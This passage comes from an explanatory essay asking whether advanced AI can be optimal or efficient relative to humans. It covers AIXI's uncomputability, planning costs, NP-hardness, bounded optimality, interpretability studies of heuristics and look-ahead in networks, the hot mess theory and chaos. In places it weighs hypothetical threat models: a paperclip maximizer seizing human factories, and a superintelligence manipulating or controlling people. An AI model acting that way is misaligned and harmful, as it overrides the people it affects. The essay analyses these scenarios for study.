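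No computer can run AIXI. The list of programs it must consider is infinite, though the weights of very long programs are tiny. A worse obstacle is that AIXI must find the programs that match its history, but some programs run forever without producing their next output, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them all. Hutter calls AIXI "only limit-computable" in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), meaning that a computer could approach the answer by running longer, but could not in general determine when it had reached it.

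Hutter therefore designed a version called AIXItl, which considers only programs that are at most l bits long and run for at most t units of time per step. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward it will earn. AIXItl uses only programs for which it has found a proof, below a set length, that they never overstate this estimate. It then takes the action proposed by the program with the highest estimate. Hutter shows that AIXItl performs at least as well as any agent that stays within the same limits and has such a proof.

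Each step takes time on the order of t · 2^l. If programs are limited to l = 100 bits, enough for only about 12 characters of ordinary text, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ of them to run. Even if each took a billionth of a second, a single step would last 40 trillion years. At one kilobyte, the number of programs has more than 2,400 digits. The search for proofs takes additional time, which, according to *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, also grows exponentially with the maximum proof length.

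AIXItl beats every agent that has t units of time per step, but it uses about 2^l times as much time as they do, so a designer can't learn from it how best to use t.

### The cost of planning ahead

Planning can require too much computation even for an agent that knows exactly how its world works. If it has b options at each step and looks d steps ahead, there are b^d possible plans. The table shows how many there are with 30 options per step, and how long a computer would take to check them all at a billion plans per second.

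| Steps ahead | Number of plans | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | under a millionth of a second |
| 5 | 24.3 million | 0.02 seconds |
| 10 | 590 trillion | 7 days |
| 15 | 1.4 × 10²² | 450,000 years |
| 20 | 3.5 × 10²⁹ | 11 trillion years |

Faster hardware helps little. With 30 possible actions at each step, a computer a million times faster could look only about four steps further in the same time, because 30⁴ is 810,000. Uncertainty makes the search even longer. If the world can respond to each action in 10 ways, the agent has to consider 300 combinations per step, and looking 10 steps ahead takes 190 million years instead of a week.

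These figures assume the agent checks every plan, but there is often a faster method. An agent that moves among 1,000 places for 40 steps, with 30 options at each step, has about 10⁵⁹ possible plans. But if the best way to continue depends only on where the agent is and how many steps remain, it can start from the last step and work backward, comparing the 30 options for each place and each number of remaining steps. This finds an optimal plan in 1,000 × 30 × 40 = 1.2 million comparisons.

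The trick works less well when the past matters. A salesman looking for the shortest tour of 40 cities has to remember which ones he has already visited. There are about a trillion possible sets of visited cities, and each extra city doubles that number.

### What NP-hardness adds

A problem with a large search space may still be easy, since someone might find a shortcut. But the theory of NP-hardness gives reasons to think that for many problems no shortcut works in every case.

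NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Sudoku is one example, since a completed grid is easy to check. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives another in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. His example is the problem of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a proposed group almost instantly by looking up 44,850 pairs. But Fortnow writes that nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all the groups.

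A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would also give a quick method for every problem in NP. The Facebook problem and the salesman's tour are both NP-hard. Fortnow says that tens of thousands of problems are equivalent in this way, so either all of them have quick methods or none do. P versus NP is the question of which is true.

Whether P equals NP remains open as of early December 2026. Most computer scientists believe that no quick method exists for solving the hardest problems in NP, as Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved the corresponding statement about formulas built from addition and multiplication, which Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes as a long-standing "warmup" for the main problem. Aaronson now thinks a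 proof that P and NP differ is not far off, but Fortnow doesn't expect to see one in his lifetime.

Researchers also used to assume that NP-hard problems take exponential time, but this turned out to be wrong for a central case. The problem called 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a logical formula of a certain type. The exponential-time hypothesis held that the time needed must grow like 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI proved this false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the main factor in the new running time as

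2^(O(n log log n / √log n)),

which eventually grows more slowly than any exponential but still much faster than any fixed power of n.

The discovery makes no practical difference to planning. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the original paper's settings that the algorithm searches exhaustively unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, more than any computer could store.

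Settling for a nearly optimal answer doesn't always avoid the difficulty. OpenAI also proved the Unique Games Conjecture in October. Aaronson explains in *Shtetl-Optimized* that this implies many optimization problems are NP-hard to approximate even slightly better than one standard method does.

But NP-hardness concerns the worst cases. Fortnow points out that even if P and NP differ, existing solvers and neural networks might work well on the problems people care about. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he asks what, apart from breaking codes, a fast algorithm for NP problems would let anyone do that they could not already do by other means. If he is right that such examples are running out, we can infer little from the theory about how far a capable system will fall short on ordinary work.

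An agent can also do well while considering only a tiny share of its options. If it draws 1,000 plans at random and picks the best, that plan will on average beat about 99.9% of all plans, however many there are. Whether this is good enough depends on how value is distributed across the plans. A delivery route in the top 0.1% may be almost as good as the best one, but a top 0.1% guess at an encryption key is worthless, because every key but one fails.

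### The best agent a machine can run

If no agent can be optimal, a limited agent still needs a way to decide what to do. The economist Herbert Simon proposed satisficing, in which the agent sets an "aspiration level" and searches until it finds an option that reaches that level.

Suppose a woman is looking for an apartment. She would rate each apartment on the market from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and the effort of each viewing subtracts 2 points. She takes the first one that meets her standard.

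| Standard | Average number of viewings | Average score of apartment | Score minus cost of viewings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 75 | 71 |
| 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| 95 | 20 | 97.5 | 57.5 |

Her best standard is 80. Holding out for 95 gets her a better apartment but leaves her worse off than accepting anything above 50. If each viewing subtracted only half a point, her best standard would rise to 90.

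Russell and Subramanian credit Simon's work with describing real decision-makers, but say it gave no general account of how to design a limited agent. Researchers could calculate the best aspiration level for some problems, but they kept the rest of the agent fixed.

Another proposal, from the statistician I. J. Good, was to maximize expected utility minus whatever utility is lost by deliberating. For each decision, the agent would do whichever calculations led to the best result overall. But choosing those calculations also takes calculation, and it can be harder than the original decision. An agent that tries to use its time well will therefore still sometimes act too hastily and sometimes overthink.

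Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality avoids the regress by judging whole programs. Let M be a machine, L the set of programs it can run, and **E** the set of environments it might face, each with a probability. Let V(l, M, **E**) be the expected utility of what happens if M runs program l. The bounded-optimal program is

l* = arg max V(l, M, **E**), over every l in L.

An optimal agent satisfies the same formula, except that the maximum covers every possible pattern of behavior, including those that no program on M can produce. Bounded optimality considers only programs that M can run, so time spent computing already counts against a program's score.

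Russell and Subramanian give the example of a computer with 8 megabytes of memory playing tournament chess. Its memory can hold 2^(2²⁶) programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of these must have the best expected results, though nobody knows which. Designers generally can't find this bounded-optimal program, just as players generally can't find the optimal move, so real systems may fall short of this standard too. They also define a looser standard, which a program meets if, on hard enough problems, it would match the best possible program when given a machine faster by some constant factor.

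In simple cases researchers can find the best program exactly, and it isn't always the one that gives the best answers. For example, suppose an agent has three procedures. The first takes 2 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds for an answer worth 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds for an answer worth 0.7. A deadline is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and the agent must then use the best answer it has. If it runs only the third procedure, it has a 30% chance of finishing, for an expected value of 0.21. If it runs only the second, it has a 50% chance of finishing, for an expected value of 0.25, and no sequence of the three does better.

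Limited computing power can also lead to a different kind of behavior. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each do better by betraying the other, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. If they have unlimited reasoning power and play a known number of rounds, the only equilibrium is for both to betray every time. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has one in the round before it, and so on back to the first. But Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman showing that players with limited memory can have an equilibrium in which they cooperate nearly all the time. A forecaster who treated these players as optimal would predict constant betrayal, when they might well cooperate.

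Psychologists have applied similar reasoning to people. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose to understand human thought as the best use of limited mental resources. Their criterion, as given in *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (2023), selects the heuristic h, a cheap rule that works well in usual cases, with the highest value of

E[u(result)] − E[cost of the time and resources used],

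out of all the heuristics that a particular brain can carry out. On this view, a bias may be a sensible bargain. *Using Resource-Rational Analysis to Understand Cognitive Biases in Interactive Data Visualizations* (2020) describes it as a tradeoff between the cost of a mistaken judgment and the time it would take to reduce the mistake.

### Errors that are not worth correcting

A bounded-optimal agent can therefore know that it makes a certain kind of error and continue to make it. Suppose a delivery company uses a program to plan van routes. The program's quick method puts a needless detour in 2% of them, and each detour wastes $1. A slower check would find every detour, but it costs 5 cents of computing per route. The check would save an average of only 2 cents per route, so the best program skips it.

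Checking is worth more when a detour costs more. If the vans carry organs for transplant and a detour costs $1,000, each check saves $20 on average and still costs 5 cents.

| | Parcels | Organs |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a detour | $1 | $1,000 |
| Average saving from a check | 2 cents | $20 |
| Cost of a check | 5 cents | 5 cents |
| What the best program does | skips the check | runs the check |

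A check is worthwhile if the probability of an error multiplied by the cost of the error is greater than the cost of the check. Here the two are equal when a detour costs $2.50. Cheaper computing, like higher stakes, makes more checks worthwhile. If a check cost 1 cent, the program should run it for parcels too.

At least for actions, this is a counterexample to the premise that an AI never keeps a flaw it knows about. The program's estimates can still be right on average. If it knows that 2% of its routes contain detours, it can add 2 cents to its cost forecast for each route with almost no extra computation, but it doesn't know which routes to fix. The errors that remain in a well-designed program are likely to be of this kind, which take separate work to find in each case.

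Bounded optimality does not imply efficiency relative to humans. A company's routing program may be the best program the company's computer can run, but a dispatcher who studies one map for a minute might still notice a detour the program missed. She can then name a better route, so the program is not instrumentally efficient relative to her in that case.

Someone who expects advanced AI to be efficient could reply that her advantage is useless, because paying her $30 an hour to spend a minute on each of the 10,000 routes would cost $5,000 and save $200. They could add that forecasters mostly care about large decisions, such as whether a paperclip maximizer will trade with humans or seize their factories. With trillions of paperclips at stake, the machine would have good reason to think for longer.

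This reply holds in many cases, but it depends on the agent being able to tell when the stakes are high, which also takes computation. Suppose that one parcel in 10,000 contains a medicine, that a detour with that parcel on board would cost $5,000, and that nothing in the program's data identifies these parcels. The medicine parcels raise the average saving from a check by only 1 cent, to 3 cents, so the best program still skips the check. A pharmacist who knows what is in the van could see that the program is making a very expensive mistake.

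### Humans have limits too

The limits on computation rule out absolute optimality in any complicated environment. They don't show that people will be able to predict a machine's errors, because human brains are also physical and can't check 10²⁹ plans or run AIXI. NP-hardness doesn't favor people over machines either, since a problem with no quick method for machines has none for people.

A machine with plenty of computing power could also add human shortcuts to its own. If experienced dispatchers look first for routes that cross themselves, the routing program can do the same. As computing gets cheaper, the program can try more of these shortcuts on each decision and would then catch more of the errors that people catch. This supports Yudkowsky's view, provided that the machine can learn the shortcuts and apply them in the right places.

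However, a machine that examines more plans than a person may still miss the ones the person would consider. If it examines a billion of the 3.5 × 10²⁹ plans that are 20 steps long, it has seen about one in every 3.5 × 10²⁰. A person might consider only ten, but if she picks them by a different method, the best of her ten may not be among the machine's billion.

There is some reason to expect AI systems to use different methods from people. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), by the psychologist Tom Griffiths, observes that humans look error-prone to psychologists but impressively efficient to computer scientists. Griffiths traces both the errors and the efficiency to limited resources, which force people to use heuristics but have also made them very good at deciding what to think about. A machine with much more memory and speed would be under less pressure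 to develop the same habits. It might rely on methods that suit its hardware and miss things that a person notices at once.

People may also have more time than the machine. A team of experts can spend a month looking for flaws in a plan that a machine might have had only a second to choose, and checking one plan is often much easier than finding a good one.

But having a month helps the experts less if they have to predict the error before the machine acts. Finding a flaw in a single plan afterward doesn't let them predict the machine's other errors unless the flaw is part of a recurring pattern. Once they have described such a pattern, the machine's developers can often remove it by adding a rule that takes little computing power. After many such corrections, the system could become very hard to correct further while remaining far from optimal.

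Limited computing power is therefore a much stronger argument against optimality than against efficiency relative to humans. It counts against efficiency only if human shortcuts will still catch errors that the machine's shortcuts miss, which depends on the shortcuts that training produces.

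## The case that trained systems remain collections of heuristics

Training a modern AI system strengthens whatever internal computations led to good results, in the situations where those results occurred. Some researchers infer that a trained system will contain a great many heuristics, each suited to particular contexts, and that a more capable system will contain more of them without merging them into a single optimizer. If so, a person who works out one of these heuristics may know in advance where it will fail, and the system will not be efficient relative to that person in those cases.

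### Values that depend on context

Shard theory, developed by the AI researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, applies this idea to what a system values. As the pseudonymous writer DragonGod summarizes it in *Contra "Strong Coherence"* (2023), the theory holds that values are "contextual influences on decision making", called shards, and that reinforcement makes them stronger or weaker.

Suppose developers reward a household robot for keeping the kitchen clean and for keeping a toddler happy. It might develop a cleaning shard that dirty dishes activate and a toddler shard that crying activates. If the child cries while the sink is full, both shards influence the robot's choice, and the stronger influence prevails. An optimal agent would instead compare all its plans using the same utility function in every situation.

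In a remark that DragonGod quotes, Turner calls utility a "measuring stick" that can help someone who cares about dogs and diamonds avoid wasting resources that could have brought more of either. He doesn't think this means the person has one utility function for every context.

DragonGod uses the theory to argue against "strong coherence", in which a system has final goals that never change and roughly maximizes the expected value of one fixed utility function. No animal works this way, and DragonGod doubts that deep learning would produce a system that does. The main evidence is that evolution selected for a single target but produced many separate values. Fear, play, friendship and love helped mammals leave descendants, but mammals value these things for their own sake. DragonGod expects trained systems, likewise, to run whatever computations were associated with high scores in the past,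 but labels the whole argument "low confidence speculation".

If trained systems remain collections of heuristics, that would weaken the usual prediction that a paperclip maximizer would seize humans' factories instead of trading. A system made of these heuristics, or "shards", might trade if its surroundings activated its trading habits and nothing prompted it to consider seizure.

One reader of the essay accepted the idea of shards but expected agents to resolve the conflicts they noticed, so that their shards stopped interfering with each other. Such an agent still wouldn't turn itself into a utility maximizer, because it would have to give up some of what it cares about now. Another critic replied that the agent could build a separate machine that was a utility maximizer. DragonGod answered that nobody knows how to design a competent one, since the only known way to make sophisticated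 systems is to search for them through something like training. The critic thought this might change within a few years, and added that a designer can always put a mind inside a loop that evaluates plans.

### Arithmetic by partial rules

Researchers can look for such rules inside a network. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models answer problems such as "226 − 68 =" in a single step. They altered the activity of individual neurons, the network's small computing units, to see which ones affected the answer. About 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to produce correct answers.

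None of the neurons they describe carries out the subtraction. One responds when the answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the score of every number in that range. Others respond to features such as an even first number. A few rules of this kind can pick out the answer between them, as in this simplified example:

- The answer is between 150 and 180.
- It ends in 8, because 16 − 8 = 8.
- It leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, because 226 leaves 1 and 68 leaves 2.

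Only 158, 168 and 178 fit the first two rules, and of these only 158 fits the third. Real networks use more rules than this, and the rules are less reliable, each raising the right answer's score only slightly. Nikankin and colleagues call such a collection a "bag of heuristics". When they switched off all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the problems it covered fell by an average of only 29 points from 95%, because other rules still favored the right answer.

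The researchers also checked whether training eventually replaces the rules with a general method, using copies of one model, Pythia-6.9B, saved at many points during training. The final set of rules built up gradually, and rules already accounted for most of the correct answers in the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic. They found no sign that a different method replaced the rules.

Later work complicates the idea that each rule belongs to one context. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) found that three Llama 3 models use a shared core of neurons for equations, word problems and Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one corrected most of the mistakes, including over 97% of those in addition and subtraction. So the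 models don't have a separate set of rules for each format, but the format still affects how well the shared rules work.

Partial rules can also produce predictable errors. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda et al., 2026) tested seven models on questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer. The reliable method is to convert both quantities to the same unit, but the models' answers more closely matched a weighted sum of two cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger. The cues conflict in this example because 110 is the larger number but the meter is the larger unit.

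For one of the models, Sasaki and colleagues analyzed pairs of metric lengths that differed by less than about 60%. The directions of the two cues explained 76% of the variation in how strongly the model preferred one answer, while the true difference in length explained 2%. Someone who knows the cues could therefore predict many of the model's mistakes from the questions alone.

However, these were fairly small models that answered without writing out their steps. A model that writes them out can convert both lengths to centimeters before comparing them, much as a person does long multiplication with a few memorized facts. A system can use heuristics for each step and still follow a sound method overall, so these results are weak evidence of how the strongest systems perform when they have time to reason.

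### Networks that look ahead

Game-playing networks provide evidence on the other side. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search, when it has to choose a move from a single pass over the board, to test whether it had learned to consider future moves or just reacted to patterns in the current position.

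The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. For each puzzle, they changed the board slightly, ran the network on the changed position, and copied its internal activity for one square into a run on the original position. If this changed the network's choice of move, that square must have held information the network needed.

The square where the player's second move would land was unusually important. Replacing the network's activity for that square in one middle layer reduced the odds of the correct first move, on average, by an amount equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. Given the network's activity, a simple classifier also identified the best move two turns ahead 92% of the time. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles in which the network was likely to look ahead, and they do not claim that it does so in every position.

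Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the finding to seven moves ahead and found signs that the network considers several lines of play, though how it looked ahead varied greatly with the position. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found something close to a planning algorithm in a network that had learned the box-pushing game Sokoban by trial and error. The network extends routes forward from the boxes and backward from the goals, and when a route meets an obstacle, it erases the last few steps so that another route can form. Each part is a simple local rule, but together the rules produce plans, so finding heuristics inside a network doesn't show that it cannot plan.

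Planning also appears in language models as they get larger. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model has to anticipate the word "accountant" to continue with "an" rather than "a". Only models with at least 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) did this consistently. In the 14-billion-parameter model, switching off the internal features for the planned word made "an" less likely.

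The models planned much less over longer stretches. When they wrote rhyming couplets, even the large ones seldom shaped a line to lead up to its rhyme, although Jack Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku did so. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested three model families with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, Ma and Rui could read information about the coming rhyme from the network's activity at the line break. But only Gemma-3-27B used the information stored there, while the others kept referring back to the word they had to rhyme with.

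A network can even compute the right answer and then output a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move Leela's network favored after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer favored the winning move but the final output was a different move. The look-ahead had worked normally in these puzzles, but the last layers favor safe play, and 87% of the solutions involve a sacrifice. When they adjusted the network's activity to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

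Leela's caution is a heuristic because it helps in ordinary games but fails in some unusual positions. It also tests the premise that an AI does not keep a flaw it knows about. The same network can estimate the chance of winning from any position. In 97% of these puzzles, it gave a higher estimate for the position after the correct move than for the one after the move it chose. These estimates could have been used to correct the mistake, but the network doesn't compare them when it chooses a move in a single pass.

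Leela's full engine does compare positions, and with enough search it finds the winning moves. This supports both the critic who suggested putting a mind inside a loop that evaluates plans and Yudkowsky's argument about error correction. But the network's bias toward caution slows the search on these puzzles, so the engine could still make some of the mistakes when time is short.

Trained networks may often combine internal models with heuristics. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) gives the example of a network trained on the board game Othello, which has an internal model of the board but also uses various brittle heuristics.

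### The hot mess theory

The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that agents generally become less coherent as they become more intelligent, which he called the hot mess theory of intelligence. His main reason is that pursuing only one goal is a very strict constraint on behavior, and complex systems are harder to constrain than simple ones. He also observed that misbehaving language models almost never seemed to be pursuing some other clear goal. Their behavior often depended on small details of wording or on chance.

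To test the theory, he recruited 14 scientists with backgrounds in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed machine learning models, living things, well-known people and human organizations, 60 entities in all. Five people, including one of the four, then ranked the entities by intelligence. Six others ranked them by coherence, which he described in three ways:

- how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behavior
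- how well its behavior fits a consistent set of goals
- how far it avoids undermining itself

One group of participants ranked entities by intelligence and a different group ranked them by coherence. Neither group was told the hypothesis. Among living creatures, organizations and machine learning models alike, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

Sohl-Dickstein treats this as a pilot study. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, perhaps because they understood the question differently. He also suggests that people may mistake plans they can't follow for incoherence. Crows, for example, might be as coherent as sea anemones but harder to understand. That problem would be worst for superhuman systems. He adds that the trend might reverse if very intelligent agents used their intelligence to become more coherent,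 as Yudkowsky expects.

Sohl-Dickstein concluded that people should worry less about a superhuman AI relentlessly pursuing the wrong goal. In a discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter restated his argument as the claim that a powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also more coherent, and called that version "obviously wrong".

Sohl-Dickstein's own essay explains how an agent could become more effective while becoming less coherent. He suggests that an agent's effective capability E is roughly its total capability C multiplied by the fraction f that it applies coherently:

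E = C × f.

Suppose an agent's total capability rises from 100 to 300 while the coherent fraction falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Its effective capability rises by half, from 80 to 120, even though it wastes 180 units instead of 20. Sohl-Dickstein thinks experiments should settle whether total capability grows fast enough to outweigh the loss of coherence.

### Optimizers among dynamical systems

Three years later, in *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026), Sohl-Dickstein and several co-authors gave a more technical reason to expect incoherence. Language models are dynamical systems, meaning that their state changes step by step according to some rule. Each word a model produces becomes part of the text from which it produces the next. They argue that a language model is not an optimizer before reinforcement learning, and that developers have to train it to act like one.

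They add that systems which optimize a fixed loss (a number for how far a system is from its goal) are "measure zero" among all dynamical systems. This means that a system drawn at random would have no chance of being one. A simple example is a point that moves on a flat surface. When it is at (x, y), let its velocity be

(ax + by, cx + dy).

The point follows the steepest path down some loss only if b = c. For four numbers drawn at random from a bell curve, the probability that b equals c is zero.

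Under a looser definition, a system counts as an optimizer if the point keeps getting closer to a target at (0, 0), by any path. About 15% of random draws meet this definition in two dimensions and about 2.5% in three, and the share keeps falling as dimensions are added. So approximate optimizers are not measure zero, but they are very rare among complicated systems. Hägele and colleagues point out in a blog post that the number of constraints needed for steady progress toward a goal often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

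In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the forum writer RobertM considered the measure-zero argument so weak that he left it to Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 to refute. Claude answered that systems that write grammatical English or do arithmetic are also measure zero, but language models clearly write English. It added that developers use a training process that pushes a system toward useful, goal-directed behavior, rather than drawing one at random. RobertM concedes that coherent optimizers may not appear without considerable effort, but says that AI companies are making that effort because they want systems that can solve very hard problems over long periods.

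This reply refutes any argument that relies on rarity alone. It doesn't show how closely a trained system will approximate an optimizer, though the comparison with English suggests the approximation could be very close without being exact. Hägele and colleagues also measured error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between repeated attempts. A later section covers those experiments.

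### Two senses of coherence

RobertM also complained that the paper gave a technical quantity the name of a familiar idea, and one of its authors agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion. Another commenter proposed separate names for two ideas that people often mix up. "Relative coherence" is how well an agent's parts work together compared with how well they could if slightly rearranged. "Absolute coherence" is the agent's ability to put many things together, such as the steps of a long project.

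The commenter thinks that Google has less relative coherence now than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it can do far more. The same can happen to a person. A student who skims a mathematics textbook may be able to solve its problems without seeing how the new theorems connect to the rest of what she knows. She can do more mathematics than before, but her knowledge fits together less well.

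One reason this happens is that the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of parts. An agent with n skills has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of skills that it might combine. Suppose it goes from 10 skills to 100 and learns to combine some of the new pairs:

| Skills | Possible pairs | Pairs it combines well | Share combined well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 36 | 80% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 990 | 20% |

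The agent can now use more than 27 times as many combinations, so it can take on many more tasks. But it now misses four in five of the combinations open to it, up from one in five.

Another commenter observed that an agent may gain more by pursuing its aims with somewhat disorganized parts than by working to organize them, so closing the gap might not be worthwhile. The delivery company made the same tradeoff when it skipped checks on its routes. The commenter expects agents with open-ended aims to put more effort into organizing themselves early on, since they have more to gain from it later.

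The danger an agent poses depends mainly on its absolute coherence. The commenter who proposed the two terms imagines a young civilization of orcas choosing its neighbors. The orcas would be safer near nematode worms than near humans, even if a worm's few behaviors fit together better than a human's many projects.

Low relative coherence matters more for whether people can improve on the agent's choices. When an agent fails to combine two of its skills, a person who sees the connection may be able to suggest a better plan. But someone far behind the agent in both skills may not understand them well enough to see the connection either.

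## The case that the world limits what more intelligence can achieve

An agent with unlimited computing power and perfect reasoning would still, on average, call a fair coin correctly only half the time. Some researchers argue that many of the tasks people care about are partly unpredictable in the same way. Every task has a ceiling, which is the best performance any agent could reach, however intelligent. If the ceiling is close to human performance, a superhuman system can't be much better than people at the task.

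Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, who investigated the question for AI Impacts, note that a task can be too easy or too hard for an agent to do much better than humans. It may be so easy, like tic-tac-toe, that people already do it almost perfectly, or so hard that no agent can do it well. They concentrate on hard tasks that involve predicting chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially over time.

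### Twelve bounces of a pinball

AI Impacts illustrates the problem with a simplified game of pinball. Three disks, each with a radius of 2 cm, stand in a triangle with gaps of 5 cm between them. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing among the disks for as long as possible. The ball moves without friction and never changes speed, so its path follows from simple geometry.

Suppose the player's aim is off by a tiny distance d. The ball then hits the disk at a point where the surface faces a slightly different way. On a disk of radius R, the direction of the surface changes by at least d/R, and the reflection doubles this. By the time the ball has crossed the gap L to the next disk, it is off course by at least

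2L/R × d = (2 × 5)/2 × d = 5d.

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by about five. If the player starts with an error the width of an atom, it grows like this:

| Bounces | Error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000001 mm |
| 4 | 0.00006 mm |
| 8 | 0.04 mm |
| 10 | 1 mm |
| 12 | 24 mm |

After 12 bounces the error is larger than a disk's radius, so a ball aimed at the center of a disk could miss the disk. More thinking doesn't help, because the player already knows the rules that govern the ball but doesn't know its starting position precisely enough.

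The number of bounces N that a player can plan is roughly

N = log(R/d) / log 5.

Someone who can aim to within a tenth of a millimeter can plan 3.3 bounces. A machine that aims a million times more precisely, to within the width of an atom, can plan 11.9. The millionfold improvement adds about 8.6 bounces (log(1,000,000)/log 5).

AI Impacts treats an atom's width as the limit of precision and cites Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which fixing an object's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain. For something as heavy as a pinball, that principle alone would allow precision finer than an atom's width. An 80-gram ball moving at a meter per second would reach the quantum limit after roughly 22 bounces, about ten more than the atom-width limit allows, though the jostling atoms in the disks would probably spoil the shot sooner. The argument still holds, because the player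 would have to aim over ten million times more finely to gain those ten bounces.

### Predicting the weather and people

Heninger and Johnson give the weather as a practical example. Simulations of the atmosphere have become steadily better at predicting the next few days, but for forecasts more than about 10 days ahead, they do worse than a guess based on local climate records.

Some features of chaotic systems are predictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. A superintelligence might find statistical patterns of this kind that people have missed. In some chaotic systems, even the statistics change unpredictably, so it would have fewer such patterns to find.

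Heninger and Johnson then ask whether human beings are chaotic. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave either chaotically or regularly. Nobody knows whether a whole brain amplifies uncertainty from the scale of atoms to the scale of decisions. Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important parts of human behavior impossible to predict. If so, even a superintelligence would struggle to gain precise, long-term control over a person, because it could not always foresee how the person would respond.

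One critic replied that people are easy to manipulate and that manipulators succeed without superhuman powers. An advertiser does not know which viewers will buy a product, but can still make money by knowing that about 2% of them will. The argument from chaos therefore counts mainly against plans that depend on a particular person doing a particular thing far in the future.

### Steering instead of predicting

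Professional pinball players rarely let the ball bounce around among the disks. They catch it on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers, and repeat the shot. AI Impacts takes this as a sign that chaos limits skill, since the players have to avoid the parts of the table where the ball's path is hard to predict. Critics take it as a sign that a skilled agent can do without such predictions, just as people who can't forecast the weather a month ahead can still build roofs to keep out the rain.

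An agent that can make corrections as it goes needs much less foresight. Suppose the pinball table had magnets that could nudge the ball before each bounce, and a player could use them to measure and correct the ball's path to within a tenth of a millimeter. Each bounce would increase that error to half a millimeter, and the next nudge would bring it back to a tenth. This player could keep the ball among the disks indefinitely, while a player with atomic precision but no magnets would lose control after about 12 bounces. The nudges could be very weak, because the bounces amplify them just as they amplify errors.

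Steering is also limited, because an agent that stops watching a chaotic system soon loses control of it. Another commenter pointed out that opponents who watch the situation closely may be able to undo an agent's small interventions before these add up to anything, even if the opponents are less intelligent. They could also base some of their decisions on random numbers that the agent can't foresee.

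Other critics object that if chaos prevented effective planning, it would have prevented humans from reaching the Moon. To show that a superintelligence could do little more than people, one would have to show that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world. The pinball calculation doesn't show this even for pinball, because its ceiling is about 12 bounces and a person who aims to a tenth of a millimeter can plan only three. A machine could still plan more than three times as many bounces.

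One commenter accepted that a superintelligence would not be omniscient but thought it could still be far more capable than humans. He imagined an AI that could do the work of 10 trillion unusually smart people, all cooperating and thinking at 100 times normal speed. It would be no better than those people at any single guess about the distant future, but it could achieve far more than humanity does now.

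### Irreducible error

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to far surpass people at only a few real-world cognitive tasks, as it has at chess. In many other areas, they argue, people already perform close to the limit, because the events themselves are partly random and most of the remaining error is "irreducible."

They made two testable predictions. The first was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. The second was that AI would not meaningfully outperform them at persuading others to act against their own interests.

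The usual measure of forecasting accuracy makes their idea precise. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event's true probability is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is

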